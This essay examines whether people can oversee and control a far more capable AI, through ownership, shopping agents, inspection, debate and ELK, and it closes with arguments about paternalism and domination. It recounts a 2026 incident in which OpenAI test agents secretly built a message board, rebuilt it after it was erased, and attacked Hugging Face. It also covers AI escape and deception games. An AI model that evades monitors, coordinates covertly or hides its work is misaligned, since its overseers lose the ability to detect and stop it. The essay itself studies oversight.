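In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story about how an economy could stop depending on human buyers. Companies adopt software that first advises managers and then replaces them, because they would otherwise fall behind their competitors. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone outside what Critch calls the "production web". They retire their human workers on generous terms and sell people abundant goods at very low prices.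 Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need to follow the trade.

Even the companies' own board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts do little to help. Under American antitrust law, they mainly consider whether a company's conduct harms consumers, for example by raising prices, and these companies' prices are low, so a standard meant to protect consumers ends up protecting the companies. In another version of the story, regulators demand detailed reports on what the spending is for. The companies are then drawn to countries with looser rules, whose economies boom, and most of the stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. People eventually agree that the companies' aims endanger them, but by then they depend on the companies and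 cannot stop them. In the end the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one company would likewise leave its rivals under the same pressure to automate. A boycott would have the same weakness, because customers who left one company in the web would probably buy from another with the same suppliers. The story ends in extinction, but buyers lose their influence much earlier, while prices are still falling and nobody has a complaint.

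Buyers who lose their wages to AI would also have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour. Employment rules favour replacing workers, because employers must pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Companies may also let AI choose their suppliers and investments, so fewer purchases between companies would reflect a person's judgement.

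### Steering as owners

People who buy half a percent of output could still own all of it. After twenty years in the example, owners would decide what happens to about 19,000 units, 190 times as much as buyers would. Shareholders can also have a say in work that a company never sells, which purchases don't influence.

But owning a company has long been different from running it. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They found that managers who owned little of the stock controlled 44% of the companies, and that those companies held 58% of the group's wealth. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T owned less than 1% of it. Shareholders with such small stakes had little reason to study the company and too few votes to change it.

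Owners have sometimes done better since then. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board because much larger funds voted with it. Those funds could follow its argument about oil investments and poor returns, but they would find it much harder to choose between two plans for the machinery on Mercury.

Owners whose needs are met would also have less reason to take part. The shareholders Berle and Means described wanted their dividends. Someone who already has everything they can use gains nothing from a larger dividend, so they would take part only if they cared about the company's work for its own sake.

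Competition may push even determined owners to stop checking their AI's plans, because a company whose board checks every large plan loses contracts to faster rivals. The boards might all prefer to keep checking, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to do so. Owners who stopped checking would not necessarily lose everything, since an AI that was loyal to them could expand as fast as its rivals and ask them later what they wanted to do with the result. But it would have to stay loyal through all the years when they weren't checking.

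*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, considers a future in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and absorb a growing share of its resources. Taxes on human consumption may then raise too little revenue, because people consume such a small share of output. The paper treats taxing the AI systems as a harvesting problem. Taxing them less now leaves more to tax later, just as cutting fewer trees now leaves more to cut later, so the best tax rate depends on how patient people are. Very patient people would tax the systems lightly for a long time, and would find out only at the end of that time whether they could still collect the rest.

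Even if ownership gives people control, most of that control goes to those who own the most. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares that households own. Unless governments spread ownership more widely, most people would have almost no say in what the AI did with the rest of its effort.

### Letting an AI do the shopping

AI could make ordinary buyers more powerful by shopping for them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's shopping features are available to more than 700 million weekly users. An AI agent can compare thousands of offers and read all their small print. It could also follow an instruction to buy only from companies that publish how they divide their computing, which would take a person days of research. If millions of people gave their agents that instruction, companies could find it worthwhile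 to serve a minority taste of the kind Scitovsky worried about.

Shopping assistants can probably help people find what they want. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research in which assistants provided by sellers increased sales and reduced returns. Fewer returns suggest that buyers were happier with their purchases, although the sellers also had their own reasons to provide the assistants.

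Other experiments show that agents can be easy to influence. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop in a realistic online store and varied the prices, the ratings and small cues of the kind that sway human shoppers. The agents' choices shifted substantially and predictably. Economists often attribute such biases to people's limited time and attention, but the agents showed these biases without having the same limits. Agents should respond to prices and ratings, but their response to the cues is more worrying because a seller can change those without improving the product.

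*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' AI agents search, ask questions and pay, and businesses' AI agents answer them. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, the buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast replies an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than good quality did. Sellers would therefore do better to spend money on faster replies than on better products. The agents' purchases would still steer production, but not in a direction that any of their customers had chosen.

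In Erlei and Meub's experiment, GPT-5.1 buyers similarly focused on price and overlooked what sellers stood to gain by cheating. Agents also differ in skill. When Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI models negotiate purchases with one another in *The Automated but Risky Game*, some got much better deals for their users than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. People who could afford better agents might therefore gain at the expense of those who couldn't, adding to the inequality that Hutt wanted to reduce with taxes.

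*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* also argues that a shopping platform has less reason to be honest once AI agents do the buying, because it can profit from exploiting their biases. A trick that fools one human shopper may annoy another, but agents built on the same model share the same biases, so a trick that works on one works on all of them. Hayek thought the example of other consumers would protect people from any one producer, but it can't if their agents share the same bias. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) examines what share of the market each product would have if AI agents made every purchase, and how much those shares would differ from one agent to another. If most people used the same agent, a product it rarely picked could disappear even though many of them would have chosen it.

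A buying agent therefore helps most with things its user can check, such as the price and whether the parcel arrived. For everything else, the user has to oversee the agent too. People could give the same shopping list to two agents from different companies and look into any large differences, but they would miss any bias the agents shared. Even a perfect agent could spend only what its user had, which in the example is about half a percent of output after twenty years.

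Agents might do more good by helping people act as shareholders, who can ask about everything a company does. An agent could read the accounts of a thousand companies, explain them in plain language and vote as the shareholder wished. But it would need accurate accounts, and the companies in Critch's story leave no record of their trade that an auditor can learn much from.

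## Whether people can inspect the rest directly

Buyers and shareholders learn about an AI's work from what it sells or reports, but inspectors could look at the work itself. Bank examiners read a bank's books even when its customers are happy, and a health inspector can check a kitchen without tasting the food. People who rely on inspection lose little if good service tells them almost nothing about the rest of the AI's work, or if most of them stop wondering about it, as long as they keep paying the inspectors and act on the findings. Inspection is the most promising way for people to be served by an AI and still stay in charge.

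An AI may even be easier to inspect than a human official. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Employers can also watch AI agents every second of the day, which would be impractical with human staff, and most people would object to it.

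### Counting chips and energy

An AI needs power stations and chips to run a large project, and nearly all the energy its computers use becomes heat, which a telescope could detect. Inspectors could add up the energy the AI collects, subtract every use it has declared, and ask about the difference. They would learn how large the difference is and, with a meter on each installation, roughly how the AI divides it. People could then judge whether the AI was keeping to an agreed limit. They would learn little about its purposes, because a chip gets just as warm whether it is designing medicines or weapons.

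The measurements would also have to be very precise. If an AI uses a million times as much energy as humanity does now, meters accurate to 0.1% could fail to detect an undeclared project that uses a thousand times as much as humanity. To rule out a project as big as present-day civilisation, the meters would need to be accurate to one part in a million. Inspectors could therefore reliably find projects that use a large share of the AI's energy, but could easily miss smaller ones that are still huge by human standards.

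Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies record more than a dozen measures of how far AI systems have taken over AI research and how this affects oversight. Some cover inputs, such as how a company divides its computing, how its researchers spend their time, and how much of its research budget pays for machines instead of staff. Others come closer to showing what the AI is doing, such as how often it makes high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has, and how often it has undermined its overseers.

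They describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by freeing researchers to check the AI's work, although they note that companies might spend the freed time on making models more capable. It could also widen the gap by producing more work than anyone can review. No single measure can show which is happening, but it would be a bad sign if AI made more of the big decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. Companies could give the most sensitive figures only to auditors or governments. Inspectors would still depend on the companies to put each piece of work in the right category, which is much harder to verify than an electricity bill.

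### Checking without understanding

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would take more than twenty years. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

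They could do this because computers are good at checking formal proofs, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as proofs that have been checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a machine running 64 processes at once, and that another took 28 minutes. People had to read only a definition about one line long, which states that every point where a certain function equals zero, apart from a known series of exceptions, has a real part of one half. Experts had vetted that line long before, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

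The communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. They had judged the proof correct before anyone fully understood it. This is the best evidence so far that people can evaluate, with little effort, something far beyond what they could have produced.

An AI able to write such a proof might also be able to find a flaw in the program that checks it. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, which led to a short burst of discoveries in Lean's checker and others. He had not seen an AI exploit such a bug without being asked to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, of which there are now 36, and by building some that are proved unable to accept a false proof. Breitner wrote the checker that took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

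It is harder to make sure that the proof is about the right thing. The communities applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post published on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog eight days before Alpöge's release. The post discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, many with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, Buzzard says that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. In one case, the paper answered an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the code proved only an intermediate step. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that the code covered the main result would have been wrong.

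To get a proof about the machinery on Mercury, people would first have to state precisely what to prove, and Lean cannot check a statement like "the machinery does good." Limits are easier to state than purposes, so people could ask for proof that a program never draws more than a fixed amount of power, sends messages only to listed addresses, and stops within a second of receiving a stop signal. They could be confident of these limits without knowing what the program was for. Such a proof would apply to a mathematical description of the machine, so inspectors would still have to confirm that the real machine matched the description. The proof also would not rule out a simulation of suffering minds, because nobody has defined suffering precisely enough for a proof checker.

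### Reading a random sample

Much of the AI's work would have no exact goal to check, but inspectors could pick pieces of it at random and read them. Suppose a fraction *p* of the pieces contains a problem, a reviewer who sees one recognises it with probability *q*, and the inspectors check *n* pieces. The chance that they catch at least one problem is

1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

If one piece in ten thousand has a problem and the inspectors check ten thousand pieces, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one, provided they recognise every problem they see. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance drops to about 10%, and they need a hundred thousand checks to get back to 63%.

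Even that assumes each check is independent. If there are ten equally likely kinds of problem and all the reviewers have learned to spot the same one, the chance of catching a problem can't rise above 10% however many pieces they read. The money would then be better spent on reviewers with different training. In the experiment with programmers and AI agents, people fixed only 39% of the hidden errors. Inspectors could estimate their own *q* by planting problems among the samples, but the estimate would cover only problems that somebody had thought of.

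Inspectors who pick pieces of work at random might also miss an enormous project because it counts as a single piece. They could avoid this by picking units of energy at random and examining the project that used each one. A project that used 1% of the remainder would then have a 95% chance of being picked at least once in 300 draws. A few hundred people could carry out those inspections in a year. The method would be nearly useless for finding a small but dangerous project, such as the design of a new virus.

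Even a 10% chance of catching a problem could be enough to deter an AI that people can still switch off, since the AI would be risking all the effort it doesn't spend on meeting their needs.

### Getting help from other AIs

Other AI systems might help reviewers recognise more of what they see. Scalable oversight methods, which often use AI, aim to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If one debater claims that a plant on Mercury only studies the Sun, the other can point to the one production line unrelated to the Sun, and the judge only has to understand that line.

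In AI-assisted review, a simpler method, one AI lists the flaws in another's work and a person checks them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such lists helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the AIs sometimes made flaws up. Larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, but they are also better at finding flaws.

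In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the overseer falls further behind. They had AI models play four games in which one player tries to get away with something and the other, usually weaker, tries to stop it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where someone rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. They then worked out how well oversight would work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of ten stages has a 95% chance of working, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance.

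When the AI was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, the overseer's chance of success was 51.7% in debate. It was 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, 10.0% for spotting malicious code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate did best because better judges won more often, while better debaters gained almost nothing. With malicious code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. People can therefore choose methods that reward the overseer's ability, but even a 51.7% success rate would be far too low for a system they might get only one chance to stop. The models also date from early 2025, and the debates assumed that both sides really opposed each other.

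*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate more directly, in experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief. People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer did not help. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

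That is real progress for people who began with the wrong idea. But they were choosing between two answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time, and the questions were about settled facts that anyone could have looked up. Replacing the people with AI judges gave mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

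Elasky and colleagues studied when debate works by having AI judges assess answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with and without an AI critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one, treating the criticism as one more opinion. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate, so this kind of help could take little effort. The result may not extend to questions such as whether a project is worthwhile, because the study covered only five pairings and used tasks whose answers a computer could verify.

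*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares having two AIs debate with having them work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the second method, and stronger judges did slightly worse. People would be weak judges of most of what a far more capable AI did, so the second method might suit them, but they would be relying on the two AIs not to agree on the same mistake.

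### Asking the AI what it knows

The AI doing the work knows more about it than any critic, so people would like to ask it and be able to believe the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is hard, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many possible plans, then chooses a plan whose result looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or make the camera show a false picture. The AI must have taken this into account to predict the picture correctly, so in some sense it knows, and people need a way to get it to tell them.

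Suppose they train it on simple cases, where they know what happened to the diamond, and reward it for correct answers. The AI could get full reward by learning to report what it knows, or by learning to predict what a person watching the video would believe and giving that as its answer. These two habits produce different answers only when the video misleads people, and in those cases the trainers don't know which answer to reward. If the trainers make a mistake, the second habit scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

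More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on them, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. If researchers could reliably train the first habit, people could detect far more. They could ask whether there were weapons on Mercury and trust the reply without understanding any of the machinery.

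Honesty from the AI would help people less with evaluation, especially of distant consequences. Everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be missing, but a project's effects in ten thousand years might include forms of life that people lack the concepts to value, even if the AI described them perfectly honestly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could judge only the near future, perhaps the next 24 hours, and choose whom they trust to judge what comes after. Most people would choose a slightly later version of themselves. Each delegate would know a little more and choose the next, until somebody understood enough to judge the distant effects. The proposal is ingenious but depends on people continuing to learn, which Mill thought they would stop doing under a ruler who managed everything well.

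### What the ants would ask for

People would also have to tell the AI what they wanted from it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct even if it were entirely willing to obey, because it would have options no human had ever imagined. Humans can't give examples of such options, so he imagines that ants have got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs by those humans.

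In the first case, the humans do only jobs that ants understand. They build bridges and spear anteaters, but when a disease arrives they don't know what to do. In the second, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on farms. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection to them. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise lead sick ants away from the colony, but aren't allowed to use a fungicide, and many colonies die.

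The sixth memoir resembles the case of the millionth. The humans may do anything as long as they leave the ant hills unchanged, and they have covered Mars and other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting ants, which don't know what a planet is. Nobody means the ants harm, but they have no say in nearly everything done on their behalf. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides after some controversy that a few ants should travel at close to the speed of light.

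Conitzer's memoirs show that oversight can require sacrifices. If people forbid everything they can't evaluate, they may be giving up the fungicide, but if they allow things they can't evaluate, they have to trust the AI's reasons.

Still, unlike ants, people have language and instruments. They can state the Riemann hypothesis and could check a proof of it that none of them could have written. They could also tell the AI to put off anything irreversible until they had learned more. Conitzer suggests that people who work on aligning AI may have in mind an AI that is less far above humans than humans are above ants. His argument is much stronger for an AI that runs Mercury than for one that is better than every human scientist.

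### What checking costs

Sometimes people could check the AI's work, but doing so would be too expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having people verify the result. The cost of doing the task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verification falls slowly because it takes human time and experience, and sometimes years of waiting to see how things turn out. AI caught on first in chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds.

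Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company can profit from using unverified work on these tasks while everyone else shares the risk. Using AI to verify AI produces false confidence when the systems have the same blind spots. Human experts may also become scarcer, since AI is taking over the junior jobs in which people used to learn. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports Catalini's view that unverified work builds up like a debt that eventually falls due. Catalini's remedies include public investment in verification, and companies that accept liability for what their AI does. Liability also worked best in the experiments with dishonest sellers, where the software always had correct information about whether a problem had been fixed.

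Most of the rest would fall in the runaway risk zone. If one in a hundred of the world's eight billion people spent ten hours a week on inspection, they would put in 800 million hours a week. An AI workforce equal to the 100 billion employees that Christiano once imagined, each working forty hours a week, would do four trillion hours of work a week, or 5,000 hours for each hour of inspection.

However, the Riemann proof shows that verification can come to require far less effort in at least one field. A model that assumes this effort changes slowly could easily underestimate such a drop. An AI with capacity to spare could also do most of the work that verification requires. If it put a tenth of its effort into proofs, records and clear explanations of the rest, that would be a hundred thousand times the effort it put into feeding and healing everyone. People would still have limited time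 to read the explanations, so they would have to choose carefully what to ask about.

### What OpenAI missed in 2026

OpenAI had most of the advantages an overseer could want when its agents attacked another company in July 2026. It owned the computers they ran on, had records of their reasoning, and could stop them. During an internal test of hacking skills, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

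OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had first used such a board on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team's repair happened to erase the board, but the people in charge of the response didn't know it existed. By 8 July the agents had a new one.

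The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face noticed it and announced it on 16 July. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it discovered their role the next day, 69 days after the first message.

So people at OpenAI had detected parts of what was happening at least twice before the attack. They failed to evaluate it because those who saw the signs didn't realise how much they mattered, and those who might have realised didn't hear about them. In the sampling formula, *n* was large enough but *q* was too small. It also helped that the victim, Hugging Face, had its own security staff. If an AI misused the remainder without harming anyone on Earth, there would be no victim to report it.

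Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible, and let the outside investigators in. They spent six days on its premises and produced a detailed account, which they could not have done without the records the agents left. But there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

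OpenAI's technical report concludes that safeguards already used in the company's products would have classified the attack as unsafe. The internal tests ran with weaker safeguards. This is the company's own assessment, made in hindsight, but it fits the dates. OpenAI was monitoring the AI that served its customers more closely than the AI it used internally.

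## Whether people who are well cared for are wronged by being kept out

Suppose an AI uses the rest of its effort well. Its machinery on Mercury looks for cures for whale diseases and watches for asteroids, and the best inspectors would find nothing to object to. People with no say in this may still have a complaint. If a man secretly manages his brother's savings and doubles them, the brother can be glad of the money and still feel wronged.

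Philosophers call this paternalism, which roughly means overriding or replacing a person's judgement for their own good. They agree on typical examples, such as a doctor who hides a diagnosis from a patient. But they define paternalism differently, so they disagree about which less typical cases count.

### Three accounts of paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent and only because one believes they will be better off. Someone who doesn't know about the interference has not consented to it.

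Seana Shiffrin cares more about whose decision it was. By her definition, quoted in Groll's *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or action for someone else's because they think theirs is probably better. The matter must also concern the other person's interests or be rightly under that person's control. They need not be acting for the other person's good. A man who rewrites his friend's speech against a new quarry because he thinks he writes better can be acting paternalistically even if he cares only about stopping the quarry.

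Jonathan Quong calls an act paternalistic if it aims to improve someone's welfare and its motive is a negative judgement about that person's ability to manage their own welfare, as Billingham (2017) explains in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*. An act can be paternalistic in this sense without taking anything away from the person. In one of Quong's examples, a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes a paper, because she expects him to watch football otherwise.

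The table applies the three definitions to four things an AI might do.

| What the AI does | Paternalistic for Dworkin? | For Shiffrin? | For Quong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies what people ask for | No | No | Only if it acts on a low view of their judgement |
| Hides the remainder to spare them worry | If they have a right to know | Yes | If it thinks they would cope badly |
| Decides how to use the remainder because it knows better | Only if this interferes with them and is for their good | If the decision was rightly theirs | Only if it is for their good and rests on a low view of their judgement |
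| Refuses to let them withdraw for their own good | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it thinks they would choose badly |

An AI that cooks what people order follows their judgement and has their consent. The accounts disagree if a man asks the AI to lock up his wine because he knows he will drink too much. He has consented, so Dworkin's second condition is not met. But the AI is acting for his good on a low view of his willpower, and Quong's definition, as Billingham gives it, makes no exception for people who share that view of themselves.

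These accounts of paternalism disagree further when the AI hides the rest of what it does. Dworkin counts withholding information as interference if the person has a right to it. People clearly have that right if they own the machines on Mercury, and less clearly if they don't. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader condition, which requires only interference with someone's decision-making. People who don't know about the machinery can't consider it when they decide whether to keep the AI. On Shiffrin's account, it doesn't matter who owns Mercury, because people's peace of mind is their own interest. Quong's answer depends on why the AI keeps quiet. If it thinks people would panic, it has a low view of how they manage their emotions. If it thinks even the most sensible person would lose sleep over the machinery, it need not be judging anyone. If it hides the machinery so that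 nobody will interfere, it is protecting itself, which neither Dworkin nor Quong would call paternalism.

An AI that cures whales because it considers this the best use of its capacity is not acting for people's good, so it is not paternalistic on Dworkin's or Quong's account, even if it does not consult people. Shiffrin's definition can cover it, but only if people had a rightful claim to decide. Watching for asteroids does serve people, so all three definitions could apply, but Quong makes an exception for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Even perfectly rational people acting separately would buy too little asteroid defence, so an AI can supply it without thinking badly of their judgement.

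Refusing to let people leave is the clearest case. Suppose a couple want to live on an island without the AI, and it stops them because they might die of something it could cure. If it stops them only to protect their baby, many opponents of paternalism would accept that reason. It could also make them wait a week while it checks that they understand the risk. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill thought it right to seize a man who was stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge was merely risky, Mill thought others should warn him and let him decide.

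### What is wrong with it when the AI is right

Quong thinks paternalism is normally wrong because it treats adults as if they couldn't plan and pursue a good life, which denies their status as free and equal citizens. In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner (2024) replies that a low opinion of someone's judgement can be accurate. A doctor who notices that a patient keeps forgetting his pills is not denying that he matters as much as she does, because equal moral status does not require equally good judgement. If Turner is right, an AI that correctly thinks people choose medicines badly does not demean them by thinking so.

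Turner accepts that such judgements can lower a person's standing in other people's eyes. He therefore finds paternalism easier to justify from a government than from a friend, because general rules single nobody out. The government still has to reassure people that it doesn't consider itself better than they are. An AI that talked with everyone daily and treated each person differently would be far less impersonal than a government.

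Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, argues that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because of what it expresses about the other person. An insult can be true, so on this view an AI could wrong people by keeping them out even if it is right about them. If two AIs put the rest of their effort to the same good use, the one that explains its choice to people treats them with more respect than the one that decides they are better off not knowing.

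Groll defends a stronger complaint. In his example, Fatima is losing her hearing and wants to go to a very loud concert. She can get there only in her friend Rob's car, and Rob hides the keys to protect her ears. The keys are his, so he has taken nothing of hers. But Groll thinks Rob has wronged her, because competent adults have a right not to have others act purely for their good without their authorisation. Gifts and surprise parties are usually fine, since the giver can assume they are welcome.

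If Groll is right, people can object when an AI hides the rest of its work from them for their own good, even if it owns every machine on Mercury. On his view the remedy also looks easy, since the AI could ask people whether they want to know, and keeping quiet would not wrong those who said no. His argument does not apply to the AI's work on the whales, because the AI isn't curing them for people's sake. Anyone who objects to having no say in that work needs a reason other than paternalism.

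### Mill's reasons for letting people judge for themselves

Mill argued that adults should have the final say in whatever concerns only themselves. He wrote in *On Liberty* that people care more about their own lives than almost anyone else does, and that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Outsiders have to rely on general rules, which may be wrong or may not fit the individual. He thought the strongest argument against public interference in private life was that the public would probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place.

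An AI that really knew better would undermine most of this. It could remember a woman's medical history and habits more accurately than she does, and advise her individually instead of applying a rule. She would keep some advantage, because the AI would rely largely on her to tell it how her headaches feel or what she hopes for from her marriage. But if its advice kept turning out better than her own plans, the AI would be more likely to be right than she would.

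Mill had other reasons that don't depend on who knows more. He thought a person's own way of living was best partly "because it is his own mode". Someone who becomes a mediocre violinist after the AI recommended accountancy has at least chosen her own way of living. Mill also wanted citizens to serve on juries and run their towns, even where officials would do it better, because they learned to judge by doing it. He repeated this point in his case against good despots. An AI might train people's judgement with mock trials instead, but it is hard to learn responsibility from decisions that affect nobody.

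One of Mill's reasons becomes stronger as the AI gets better. He imagined a government that ran the railways, banks, insurance companies, universities and charities and paid everyone who worked in them. He concluded in *On Liberty* that such a country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected legislature. He thought a more efficient administration with abler staff would make this worse, partly because nobody outside the administration would have enough practical experience to criticise it.

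None of this gives people a right to direct the remainder of the AI's effort, since Mill's principle protects choices that concern only the chooser. But in discussing the power of husbands and fathers, Mill also wrote that nobody should be free to do as he likes in acting for someone else "under the pretext that the affairs of another are his own affairs". He thought the state should keep a "vigilant control" over any power it allows one person to have over others. The same rule fits an AI on which everyone depends. It would justify overseeing any part of the remainder that gives the AI power over people, and perhaps leaving the rest alone.

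### A kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that such power over people makes them unfree, even if nobody uses it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes his definition, which says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. A slave with a kindly master may live undisturbed for forty years, but the master could change his mind at any time. The slave will probably also adjust his behaviour to please the master without being told to.

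Pettit accepts some interference. An alcoholic, for example, may be grateful to a friend who locks up the drink. But a slave with a kinder master still needs what Pettit calls antipower, some means of holding the master to account. On this view, people gain no freedom from the AI's good use of its spare capacity. An AI with a million times the capacity it needs to look after them could turn that capacity against them, so its domination grows with the spare capacity, even while the AI uses all of it to help whales.

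Critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that having the capacity to interfere with people isn't enough to make them unfree. Kramer imagined a giant, far stronger and cleverer than anyone else in his community, who could rule everyone but hates the idea and lives apart from them. It seems odd to call his neighbours unfree. For these critics, freedom depends on how likely interference is. A slave who has to flatter his master has lost some freedom, because he can't both speak his mind and escape punishment. He could do both if his master would never punish him.

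Pettit's test may also imply that everyone is unfree. Any five of a man's neighbours could overpower him, but a court would punish them, so they could not do it "with impunity", as the test requires. But every society contains a majority large enough to control the courts too, and that majority could overpower him with impunity.

The objection works well for the giant because Kramer's readers know that the giant will never interfere. People living with an AI would have no such assurance, and they could learn very little from years of good care about the chance that it would one day interfere. When people can't estimate that chance, they can reasonably worry about the capacity to interfere. Even someone who rejects Pettit's definition of freedom therefore has reason to want a way of checking and stopping the AI.

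Hamilton also reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves officials less room for whim and prejudice. The argument is plausible for a program that calculates housing benefit from published rules, but an AI that chooses what to do with the rest of its effort has as much discretion as any master.

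### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Alexander's case for handover assumes that good service makes a government worth obeying. Joseph Raz developed a careful version of this idea. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers Raz's version the most promising route to legitimate AI authority. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. A diabetic has good reason to keep her blood sugar steady. If she does this better by following her doctor's instructions than by working out her own doses, the instructions have authority for her, even if she doesn't understand the biochemistry.

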